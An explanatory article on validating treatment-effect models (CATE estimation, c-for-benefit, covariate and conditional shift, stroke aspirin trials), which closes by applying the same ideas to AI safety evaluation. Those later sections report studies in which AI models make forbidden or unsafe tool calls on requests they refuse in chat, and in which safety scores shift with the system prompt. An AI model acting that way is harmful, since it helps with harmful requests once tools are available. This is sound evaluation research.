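# Internal and external validation of treatment-effect models, and what the gap between them means for AI safety evaluations

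## Treatment-effect models and the two kinds of validation

A treatment-effect model is a statistical model that uses what a doctor knows about a patient before treatment to predict how much the treatment will change that patient's risk of some outcome. Interest in these models comes largely from drugs with a small average benefit. Among 30,510 heart-attack patients in the GUSTO-I trial, 6.3% of those given the clot-dissolving drug tPA died, compared with 7.3% of those given an alternative, streptokinase (Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect by risk modeling*). Early aspirin after a stroke has an effect of about the same size, preventing roughly 10 deaths or non-fatal recurrent strokes per 1,000 patients in the first few weeks (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*).

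An average risk reduction of one percentage point is worth having across a whole population, but it doesn't show which patients should get the drug. The drug could lower everyone's risk by one point, or it could lower risk by five points in half the patients and raise it by three points in the other half. In the first case doctors should offer it to nearly everyone, but in the second they need a way to tell which half a patient is in before prescribing it.

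### What a trial can and cannot measure

Statisticians describe treatment effects using potential outcomes. Let $Y$ be 1 if a bad event such as death happens and 0 if it does not. Patient $i$ has two potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ without it. The treatment's effect on that patient is the difference, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. It equals −1 if the treatment prevents the event, +1 if the treatment causes it, and 0 if the outcome is the same either way.

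Nobody can observe this difference, because a patient either gets the treatment or does not. Someone who took aspirin and survived might have survived without it. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference. A bigger trial does not solve it, because each added patient is also missing one outcome.

The average over a population is another matter. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

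where $E$ stands for the mean across everyone in the population. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug. The treated patients are then a random sample of all the patients, so their death rate estimates the rate that would hold if everyone took the drug. The untreated patients are a random sample too, and their death rate estimates the rate with no drug at all. Subtracting one rate from the other gives an unbiased estimate of the ATE, although no single patient supplied both numbers.

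The coin toss matters a great deal here. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, give the example of suicidal patients who arrive at an emergency department. Doctors decide whom to admit partly on how severe the case looks, so a plain comparison of admitted and discharged patients would mix the effect of admission with the reasons for it. (Even a randomized comparison needs some assumptions, for instance that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome. A support group in which treated patients pass on what they have learned would break that one.)

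Between the average for everybody and the unobservable effect on one person lies the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x].$$

$X$ is a list of characteristics measured before treatment, and $x$ is one profile, such as a 55-year-old woman with a systolic blood pressure of 120. The CATE is the average effect among people who share that profile. Many medical papers call it the individualized treatment effect. That name is misleading because, as *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) points out, the quantity describes groups of people with the same measured characteristics. Two patients with the same profile get the same prediction, even if the drug would help one and harm the other.

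An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size or direction of the treatment effect depends. Whether a characteristic counts as one depends partly on the scale used to measure the effect. The same tutorial describes a treatment that lowers the log odds of an event by one unit in every patient. It reduces a 50% risk to 27%, a benefit of 23 percentage points, but reduces a 27% risk to 12%, a benefit of only 15. Absolute benefit can therefore differ between patients because their untreated risks differ, and a model can detect that variation even if no patient responds unusually to the drug.

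### Estimating the CATE

In principle, an analyst could collect everyone with profile $x$ and compare the treated with the untreated. With more than a handful of characteristics, this becomes impossible because a trial will have few or no patients in each arm who match a given profile exactly. A model has to use data from similar patients. There are many ways to do this, but two come up most often.

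The T-learner ("T" for "two") uses two separate models to predict the outcome from patients' characteristics, one fitted to the untreated patients and the other to the treated patients. For a new patient, the analyst runs both models and subtracts to get $\hat\tau(x) = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x)$, where $\hat\mu_1$ is the predicted risk with treatment and $\hat\mu_0$ the predicted risk without it. Either model can use any prediction method, from logistic regression to neural networks. But the analyst tunes each model to predict outcomes, and nothing in the procedure makes the difference between them accurate. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, show this with an invented dataset in which the treatment has exactly the same effect on everyone. There are only ten treated cases, so the analyst fits a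 straight line to them. The control cases are plentiful, and a more complicated curve with two jumps fits them better. Both choices are sensible, but the jumps remain when one prediction is subtracted from the other, so the constant effect appears to vary.

A causal forest, introduced in Wager and Athey's *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015), searches directly for variation in the treatment effect. The algorithm builds a tree by splitting patients on one characteristic at a time (age above or below 25, for example), favouring cut points where the estimated treatment effects on the two sides differ most. It keeps splitting until the groups, called leaves, are small. The estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of the treated patients minus the average outcome of the untreated. A forest has many such trees, each grown on a different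 random subsample, and its prediction for a patient is the mean of the trees' estimates. Wager and Athey also require "honesty": the algorithm chooses the splits with one part of the data and estimates the effects in the leaves with another. Otherwise, if it chose a split because the difference looked large by chance, the same chance difference would appear in the estimated effects. The main simulations in *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) omit honesty, partly because it needs large samples and partly because forests without it had done better in earlier simulations of trial-like data.

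Both methods can produce a spread of predicted effects even when the true effect is the same for everyone in the trial. A wide spread is therefore no evidence that patients differ in how they respond. Showing that they do requires testing the predictions on patients the model has not seen.

### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on held-out cases from the same source as its training data. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used a random two thirds of a trial's patients for training and the rest for testing. External validation tests the model on cases from another source, such as a different trial, a different period or live use. Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. In *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023) trained models on a random 70% of one diabetes-prevention trial and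 tested them on the other 30% to "mimic external validation". This test was internal, because the 30% came from the same trial, with the same entry criteria and years of recruitment.

The distinction matters because a reported score can be too high for two reasons. Optimism is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the score in the setting where people will use the model. Some of it comes from overfitting, which means the model has fitted chance patterns in its training data and so scores better on those patients than on held-out patients from the same trial. In the stroke data that Chen and colleagues analysed, one method fell from 0.972 to 0.491 between the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The rest comes from a change of setting, which a random split of one trial's patients can't measure. A score on held-out patients may be accurate for the trial's population and still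 too high for another hospital, either because the mix of patients differs (covariate shift) or because patients who look the same respond differently (conditional shift). If a model scores 0.70 on its training data, 0.60 on held-out patients and 0.52 in a new trial, it has lost 0.10 to overfitting and 0.08 to the change of setting.

Simulated trials let researchers measure both losses separately, because the researchers set the true treatment effects. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2022) trained models on simulated trials of 500 to 1,000 patients. It then scored them on the training patients, on resampled versions of the training data, on 1,000 new patients from the same population, and on 1,000 patients from a second population with a different average effect and a different pattern of variation around it. Scores for ranking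 patients by benefit were too high on the training data, especially in small trials. Resampling removed most of that bias on average, but its estimates varied widely from one simulated trial to the next. It also still made the predicted sizes of the effects look more accurate than they were. Independent data gave unbiased estimates, and those from the second population correctly showed when a model did not fit there. The paper therefore recommends validating such models in independent data.

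### Scoring effects that nobody observes

Ordinary predictions can usually be checked against a test set. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on many days, we can count how often it rained on those days. A treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, but each patient's record shows only one of them. This is as true of held-out patients as of training patients, so Wager and Athey describe directly evaluating effects on a test set as impossible in general.

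How well a model predicts outcomes is a poor guide to how well it predicts treatment benefit, but for a long time researchers usually checked the outcome predictions instead. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2018) proposed a new measure in *The proposed 'concordance-statistic for benefit' provided a useful metric* because the conventional ones do not capture how well a model predicts benefit. In a simulated trial of 3,600 patients, Maas and colleagues show that a model's predicted risks can agree reasonably well with what happened when its predicted treatment effects do not. Age and severity of illness may account for most of the differences in risk, while the treatment effect is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the risks with and without treatment. Modest errors in either risk can therefore be larger than the effect itself.

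The analyst can test the model's predictions against the average effect in a group. To do this, the analyst sorts the held-out patients by predicted effect, divides them into, say, five equal groups, and compares the outcomes of treated and untreated patients within each group. Because the predictions use only characteristics recorded before randomization, the comparison within each group is still randomized. If the model is good, the group with the largest predicted benefit will also have the largest observed benefit, and the predicted and observed benefits will be roughly the same size.

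Dividing patients into groups makes the estimates less precise. In a trial with 10,000 patients in each arm and a risk of death near 10%, the 95% margin of error on the average effect is about 0.8 percentage points either way. Splitting the trial into five groups increases the margin for each to about 1.9 points. If only a third of the patients were held out for testing, each group's margin would exceed three points, which is large when the average effect is one point. Hoogland and colleagues add that the choice of cut points is arbitrary, so two analysts can get somewhat different results from the same predictions. Partly for these reasons, researchers also use single-number scores.

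#### C-for-benefit

The c-for-benefit, the measure that van Klaveren and colleagues proposed, scores how well a model ranks people by benefit. It adapts a familiar score for ordinary classifiers, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For treatment effects there are no known positive cases, so the method builds a substitute out of pairs:

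1. Match each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted effect, or similar characteristics.
2. Read off the observed result of each pair. If the treated patient lived and the untreated one died, the pair counts as a benefit. The reverse counts as harm, and two equal outcomes count as no effect.
3. Compare pairs with each other, skipping comparisons where the observed results are equal. The score is the share of comparisons in which the pair with the better observed result also had the larger predicted benefit.

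The score is 0.5 when the predictions carry no information about who benefits. A score of 0.5 is also expected when treatment effects do not vary between patients, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether the model missed real differences or there were none to find.

A score of 1 is out of reach in practice because outcomes within any one pair depend so much on chance. In a simulation by Maas and colleagues, the model that had generated the data scored only 0.639. In *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026) set up 20 artificial populations in which the true CATE was known, so that no matching was needed, and computed the c-for-benefit of a model that predicts it without error. The scores ranged from 0.537 to 0.977. The highest came from populations with many people almost certain to benefit and many almost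 certain to be harmed. Where effects clustered near zero, which the paper describes as common in trial data, even perfect predictions scored low. A c-for-benefit of 0.55 could therefore be close to the best possible in one trial and a poor result in another.

*Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) raises more serious problems. It constructs a case in which the best possible predictor scores 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. In this example, 74% of patients with low-grade tumours benefit from surgery and 25% are harmed, while for high-grade tumours the figures are 68% and 14%. The high-grade patients gain more on average (0.54 against 0.49), so a correct model ranks them first. But the score counts only which patient did better, not by how much, so it gives too much weight to the larger share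 of low-grade patients who benefit and too little to their greater risk of harm. Xia and colleagues also found that the method of matching can change the score, usually by less than 0.05 but by as much as 0.25 in one artificial population. Small departures from 0.5 in either direction are therefore weak evidence about a model.

#### The calibration-based pseudo R-squared

Ranking is only part of what a doctor needs. If a drug has side effects, it matters whether the expected benefit is one point or five. Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies*, devised a score for the sizes of the predicted effects. It starts from the grouping described above and asks how far the predictions miss, compared with a much simpler rule that assigns every group the trial's overall average effect:

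$$R^2_C = 1 - \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\lvert \text{predicted}_k - \text{observed}_k \rvert}{\sum_k w_k\,\lvert \text{overall} - \text{observed}_k \rvert}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of patients in group $k$. "Predicted" is the model's mean predicted effect in the group, "observed" is the difference between the randomized arms in that group, and "overall" is the average effect in the whole sample. The best possible score is 1, and there is no lower limit.

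Suppose a model sorts patients into two equal groups. It predicts that the drug changes the risk of death by −5 percentage points in one group and by +3 in the other. Comparing the trial's arms gives observed effects of −2 and 0 in those groups, respectively, and −1 overall.

| | Predicted effect | Observed effect | Miss by the model | Miss by the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −5 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
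| Group B | +3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The score is 1 − 3/1 = −2. A negative score means the predictions are less accurate than a single average effect applied to everyone. Predicting −1 for both groups would have scored 0, and predicting −2 and 0 would have scored 1.

The model in this example correctly ranks group A as benefiting more than group B, and a c-for-benefit computed on the same patients could well be above 0.5. Its average prediction is also right. But it exaggerates the difference between the groups, predicting effects eight points apart when they are two points apart. A doctor who trusted it would tell the patients in group B that the drug endangers them, which the trial gives no reason to believe. Overfitted models tend to exaggerate in this way because they treat chance differences between patients as differences in effect.

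When the observed effects in the groups barely differ from the overall effect, the score's denominator is close to zero, and modest errors by the model produce large negative scores. A score of −5 is therefore not necessarily much worse than −2. Each model also sorts patients into its own groups, which is why Dwivedi and colleagues caution against comparing scores across models. They regard a good score as necessary but not sufficient for a good model.

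They developed it while reanalysing VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 patients took either the painkiller Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. They applied 18 popular methods of estimating the CATE, including a T-learner and a causal forest. On the patients used for fitting, every score lay between 0 and 1. On held-out patients from the same trial, the methods generalized poorly, although some of the groups with the most extreme predictions held up. A bad overall score can therefore hide a subgroup worth following up, which only the group-by-group comparison would reveal.

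Evaluators who test an AI model's safety also work from a sample, using a limited set of prompts to infer how the model will behave elsewhere. When the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts but users' prompts do not, evaluators have to ask how far that inference holds. Researchers face the same question when they apply a treatment-effect model outside the trial used to develop it.

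## Why a random split cannot reveal a change of setting

When a model makes more errors in a new hospital than on held-out patients from the trial it was trained on, the cause may be covariate shift (a different mix of patients), conditional shift (different outcomes for similar patients) or both. A few lines of algebra separate these two causes and show why a random split cannot detect either.

### Splitting the gap in two

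Call the setting that supplied the training data the source, and the setting where people will use the model the target. Sort cases into types $x$ by everything measured about them (women of 55 with high blood pressure, for example). Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the share of cases of type $x$ in the source and the target, and let $\ell_S(x)$ and $\ell_T(x)$ be the model's expected error on those cases. The overall error in each setting is an average over types:

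$$\text{source error} = \sum_x \ell_S(x)\,p_S(x), \qquad \text{target error} = \sum_x \ell_T(x)\,p_T(x).$$

Now imagine a hybrid setting with the target's mix of cases but the source's error on each type. Its overall error is $\sum_x \ell_S(x)\,p_T(x)$. Moving from the source to the hybrid changes only the mix, and moving from the hybrid to the target changes only the errors. Adding the two steps gives

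$$\text{target error} - \text{source error} = \underbrace{\sum_x \ell_S(x)\,\bigl(p_T(x) - p_S(x)\bigr)}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \bigl(\ell_T(x) - \ell_S(x)\bigr)\,p_T(x)}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same decomposition but calls conditional shift "outcome shift".

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 80% of the source trial's patients are younger, its error rate in the trial is 14%. In a hospital where half the patients are older, the error rate would be 20% if nothing else differed, so covariate shift adds 6 percentage points. If the model is wrong about 40% of that hospital's older patients instead of 30%, the error rate rises to 25%, and conditional shift accounts for the extra 5 points.

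A random split of the trial estimates the 14%, because the held-out patients have the source's mix and errors. Neither $p_T$ nor $\ell_T$ enters the calculation. The margin of error is about 2 points with 1,000 held-out patients and about 0.2 with 100,000. Adding patients makes the estimate of 14% more precise but does not bring it closer to the hospital's 25%.

Either term can be negative, so a model can do better in a new setting, or the effects of the two shifts can cancel out. A small overall change can also hide a large change in one subgroup. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop could come from a severe failure in a single subgroup.

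The total gap is fixed, but how the formula divides it between covariate shift and conditional shift depends on which change comes first. If the errors in the example change before the mix does, conditional shift accounts for 2 points and covariate shift for 9. $\ell_S(x)$ is also undefined for a type of case that never occurs in the source. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare errors only on types common to both settings, and count poor performance on rare or unseen types separately.

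In one example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The right fix depends on the cause of the drop. If Maryland just has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, refitting the model with more weight on them may be enough. If Maryland has kinds of people who are missing from the West Virginia data, someone has to survey them. And if people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, the model needs new outcome data from Maryland or additional characteristics that account for the difference.

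### An effect modifier that nobody measured

For a treatment-effect model, the error on type $x$ can be measured as the distance between the predicted and the true CATE. That error can grow in a new setting even if the drug's effect on each individual stays the same.

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points in people with a certain trait and raises it by 2 points in people without it. The trial did not record the trait. Among patients with a given set of measured characteristics, 80% in the source trial have the trait, compared with 20% in the target hospital.

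| | Source trial | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the trait | 80% | 20% |
| True CATE | 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 2 = −2.8 | 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = +0.8 |
| Model's prediction | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Error, in points | 0 | 3.6 |

The model's predictions are exactly right in the source. About 80% of the held-out patients have the trait too, so a large enough test would find an effect of about −2.8 percentage points and the model would pass. Doctors in the target hospital who followed the model would expect to prevent 28 deaths per 1,000 patients of this type, but they would instead cause 8 deaths per 1,000.

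The usual way to correct for a different mix of patients is to reweight the source. Each source patient of type $x$ gets the weight $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which gives more weight to types that are more common in the target than in the source. The model's average error in the reweighted source is then the error in the hybrid setting, $\sum_x \ell_S(x)\,p_T(x)$. Reweighting therefore accounts for all of the covariate shift but none of the conditional shift. In the example, every patient of the type gets the same weight, with or without the trait, so the share with the trait stays at 80% and the estimated effect stays at −2.8.

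If the trial had recorded the trait, there would be two types of patient instead of one, with CATEs of −4 and +2 in both settings. The difference between the settings would then be entirely covariate shift, and reweighting could correct for it. Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift therefore depends partly on what researchers measured.

Something like this may have happened with 17OHP-C, a progestin injection meant to prevent repeat preterm births. In the Meis trial of 463 American women, it lowered the rate of preterm birth by 18.6 percentage points. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it on condition that a second trial confirm the benefit. That trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries under the same protocol. The preterm birth rate was 1.2 points higher with the drug than with placebo, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew the drug.

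The women in the two trials had very different risks of preterm birth. In the placebo groups, 54.9% of the Meis participants had one, compared with 21.9% in PROLONG, so perhaps the drug helps only women at high risk. In *Clarifying contradictions*, Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025) tested whether recorded differences between the women, including number of earlier preterm births, age, race, weight and smoking, could explain the disagreement. If they could, adjusting the Meis result to the PROLONG population should have removed the benefit, but it stayed at 18.6 percentage points. Adjusting the PROLONG result to the Meis population should have produced a large benefit, but gave a 5.2-point increase in preterm births.

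Virkud and colleagues suspect an unmeasured effect modifier, such as access to good care, but their evidence is weak because the intervals are very wide (from −55.9 to +8.8 points for the adjusted Meis result). Chance may also have contributed. In Meis, 41% of the placebo group but only 28% of the treated group had already had more than one preterm birth, so the groups may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

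### Other sources of conditional shift

A treatment's effect can change even if the patients are alike. The target hospital may use a lower dose or have a different comparator (the treatment patients would otherwise get). In GUSTO-I, tPA had a one-point advantage over another clot-dissolving drug, and its advantage over no such drug would presumably be larger. The effect also depends on how long patients are followed. A drug that delays deaths by a few months shows a benefit at three months and none at five years.

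Outcome definitions can differ too. The main outcome in Meis was delivery before 37 weeks, whereas one of PROLONG's two main outcomes was delivery before 35 weeks. Virkud and colleagues removed this difference from their comparison by using 37 weeks for both trials.

Another possible source of the gap is the monitoring, counselling and additional treatment that participants receive because they are in a trial. If extra check-ups prevent one death per 100 patients in both arms, the treatment effect does not change, because it is the difference between the two arms' death rates. But if the check-ups catch a side effect that only the drug causes, the drug will look safer in the trial than in a clinic without them. In *Comparing randomized trials*, Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) show that treatment effects can therefore differ between two trials even when the standard conditions for carrying an effect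 from one population to another all hold.

### What transport methods assume

Transport methods estimate a treatment's effect in a target population from a study done elsewhere. Some reweight the study's patients, some predict outcomes from patients' characteristics and average the predictions over the target population, and some combine the two. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, list four assumptions that all of them need:

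- The original study gives an unbiased estimate for its own participants.
- Researchers have measured and adjusted for every effect modifier whose frequency differs between the study and the target.
- Every type of patient in the target also appears in the study.
- One person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and both settings measure outcomes in the same way.

Randomization largely ensures the original study's validity, and researchers can use the data to check how well the patient types overlap. They usually can't check whether they have measured every relevant modifier, because the target has no trial to compare with. Adamson and colleagues advise against trying to transport results when the assumptions are unreasonable, and suggest collecting data in the target if the gaps are too large.

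Short of that, researchers can ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) adds a hypothetical bias to the transported effect and increases it until the sign reverses. In the example of the unmeasured trait, the sign reverses at a bias of 2.8 points, and the true bias is 3.6. If a trial recorded a modifier but the target population's data lack it, researchers can try a range of plausible frequencies for the modifier in that population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) shows that this does not work for a modifier the trial never recorded, because the trial then provides no estimate of how much the modifier matters.

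Evidence from social science suggests that adjusting for measured characteristics often does not fully account for differences between settings. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The observed results fell outside the prediction intervals too often, so real differences between sites remained after the adjustment.

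Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standard scale, conditional shift was often smaller than covariate shift, so the measured differences between two sites can indicate how much to allow for the unmeasured ones. But these laboratories were all trying to follow the same procedure. The researchers warn against expecting the same pattern when, say, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

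### A test of whether CATEs agree across countries

When the same trial runs in many places, researchers can test for conditional shift directly. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) uses data on 18,189 patients from 31 countries in the International Stroke Trial, which randomized patients to early aspirin or no aspirin. The paper tests whether aspirin had the same average effect in every country among patients with the same age, sex, blood pressure, level of consciousness and use of a CT scan. The outcome was death or dependency after six months, and its frequency ranged from 32% in one country to 80% in another.

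The result depended on the rule for excluding rare patients. Some patient profiles hardly occur in some countries, and the method gives those few patients very large weights unless the analyst excludes them. With a loose exclusion rule, the test narrowly rejected equal effects (p = 0.046). With a stricter rule, it did not reject them (p = 0.706), but the effective sample fell from 15,805 to 9,349. In Armendariz and Huber's own simulations, the test wrongly rejected equal effects in 8 to 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%, which further weakens the borderline result. The data therefore do not settle whether aspirin's effect differs between countries for similar patients.

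Even a clear finding of equal CATEs would have two possible explanations. Unmeasured traits might not alter the effect of aspirin, in which case the CATEs should hold in a new country too. Or they might alter it but be equally common in all 31 countries, in which case the effects could still differ in a country where those traits are rarer. Armendariz and Huber consider the second explanation less plausible when the sites differ greatly.

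### When a split is too optimistic about its own source

A random split can get even the source error wrong if information about the test cases leaks into training.

Near-duplicates are one way test data can leak into training data. If the same patient appears twice in a dataset under different record numbers, a random split may put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The same happens with language models on a much larger scale. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

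They then measured how much such duplicates raise scores. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, into halves and trained the model on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but that comparison is less informative because the model scored near chance there. When duplicates made up a more realistic 4 in every 10,000 training items, scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Testing only on the unseen half would have suggested a large improvement in reasoning, but much of the gain was probably specific to MuSR.

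A similar error can arise when training and test data come from the same sites. A random split of patients from seven hospitals puts every hospital in both sets, so a model can score higher by using quirks of each hospital's records. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the same artefact can survive on both sides of the split. The score is accurate for new patients at those seven hospitals, but too high as an estimate for similar hospitals in general.

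Leaving out a whole hospital at a time gives a fairer estimate than a random split. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports that a model for identifying the cause of respiratory infections had an AUC of 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 when the test hospital had contributed no training data, even though all seven hospitals were in one Chinese province and followed the same protocol. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* describes a similar pattern across 18 studies. Scores from random splits fell substantially on new studies, while scores from leaving out one study at a time fell much less. Still, leaving out hospitals tests only for differences within the dataset. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* notes that it does not guarantee good performance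 in kinds of hospital that the dataset lacks.

Repeated selection on the test set is a third route. Suppose 20 models all have a true score of 0.60, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.02. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.64 on average, and the extra 0.04 is due to chance. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the model on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The effect can be small in large datasets. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* used the records of about 41,000 hospital patients to predict deaths, and reports an AUC of 0.814 for the nested method, against 0.818 to 0.821 for simpler methods.

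### From patients to prompts

The decomposition also applies to an AI model. Let $x$ be a prompt and $\ell(x)$ the probability that the model fails on it in a given environment of tools, instructions and users, for instance by helping with a harmful request. Covariate shift means that users send some kinds of prompt more or less often than the testers did. Conditional shift means that the model fails on the same prompt more or less often because the environment is different.

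In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) provide a fairly clean example of conditional shift. They gave six models the same requests and tools, such as a function for looking up patient records, but varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. In one version they told the model to check that each action was authorized, and in another they encouraged it to use its tools freely. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call changed by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for current models.

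Adding tools can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models such requests, first in an ordinary chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest figure came from a model that seldom used tools, but every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe. The paired requests had the same purpose, but the versions with tools named the tools to use, so some of the difference could be covariate shift. The wording is unlikely to explain all of it, because *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals appears once a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

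The same arithmetic applies to any error averaged over any set of cases, so held-out test prompts estimate the failure rate only for the testers' mix of prompts in the testers' environment. Reweighting those prompts to match what users ask about corrects the mix but not the effect of the environment. Evaluators can turn conditional shift into covariate shift by recording more variables, as the trial could have done with the missing trait. If $x$ includes the system prompt and the available tools, a change in either becomes a change in the mix of cases.

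Other parts of the analogy rest on assumptions. Long prompts are rarely identical, so evaluators have to group them into types, and the choice of groups affects how much of a gap counts as covariate shift. Researchers also often write the test prompts themselves, as in both of these tool-use studies, so the source frequencies may reflect their choices rather than any population of users. Most drug trials can assume that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes, but users influence one another. If someone posts a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, thousands of others may copy it.

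The evaluator's task is easier in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same prompt many times in both environments and compare the failure rates, whereas a patient either gets the drug or does not. An evaluator with access to the real tools and instructions can estimate much of the conditional shift before release, although simulated users may not behave like real ones.

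## Aspirin after stroke, tested within and across two trials

Chen and colleagues ran internal and external validation on the same models, using two large trials of early aspirin that were both published in 1997. The organisers had planned a joint analysis, so both trials recorded much the same information about each patient on entry. The treatment and outcomes still differed in several ways.

| | International Stroke Trial | Chinese Acute Stroke Trial |
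|---|---|---|
| Patients | 19,435 | 21,106 |
| Hospitals | 467 | 413, all in China |
| Aspirin | 300 mg a day for 14 days | 160 mg a day for 4 weeks |
| Comparison | No aspirin | Placebo |
| Deaths counted | Within 14 days | Within 4 weeks |
| Death or dependency | At 6 months | At discharge, by 4 weeks |

*Targeting aspirin in acute disabling ischemic stroke* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that 62% of the international patients were dead or dependent (needing another person's help with everyday activities) at six months, compared with 31% of the Chinese patients at four weeks. The patients also differed in age, stroke severity and stroke type. If a model had worked in one trial and failed in the other, it would have been hard to tell whether the dose, the follow-up or the patients were responsible.

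### Seventeen methods and several kinds of test

Chen and colleagues fitted 17 methods. Twelve, including five versions of the T-learner, estimate treatment effects from ordinary prediction models. Three, including the causal forest, are based on decision trees, and two are neural networks. The models used 16 characteristics that both trials recorded, including age, sex, blood pressure, level of consciousness, hours since the stroke and eight kinds of neurological deficit. For tests within the international trial, the researchers added region, recent aspirin use and type of stroke.

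They tested the models in four ways:

- They trained on a random two thirds of one trial's patients and tested on the rest, repeating some of these analyses with up to 1,000 different splits.
- Within the international trial, they trained on European patients and tested on everyone else.
- They merged the two trials and split the combined patients at random.
- They trained on one trial and tested on the other, in both directions.

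The tests within a single trial used death or dependency as the outcome. The merged and cross-trial tests required an outcome that both trials had measured at similar follow-up times, so they used death alone, within 14 days in one trial and within four weeks in the other.

### The held-out patients exposed the failure

Most of the models passed the checks researchers commonly rely on. The predicted treatment effects had a similar spread in training and held-out patients, and even the simple models predicted outcomes well. But the predicted effects did not match the differences between the trial's arms. With a T-learner based on logistic regression, training patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did do worse with it than without it, but this pattern was absent in the held-out patients.

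These are some of the scores that Chen and colleagues report for a random split of the international trial:

| Method | C-for-benefit, training | C-for-benefit, held-out | Pseudo R-squared, training | Pseudo R-squared, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
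| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

On held-out patients, all 17 methods had a c-for-benefit between 0.491 and 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. The pseudo R-squared was negative for 14 of the 16 methods that had one, which means those 14 were less accurate than predicting the trial's average effect for every patient. The random forest's error was almost seven times the error of that average prediction.

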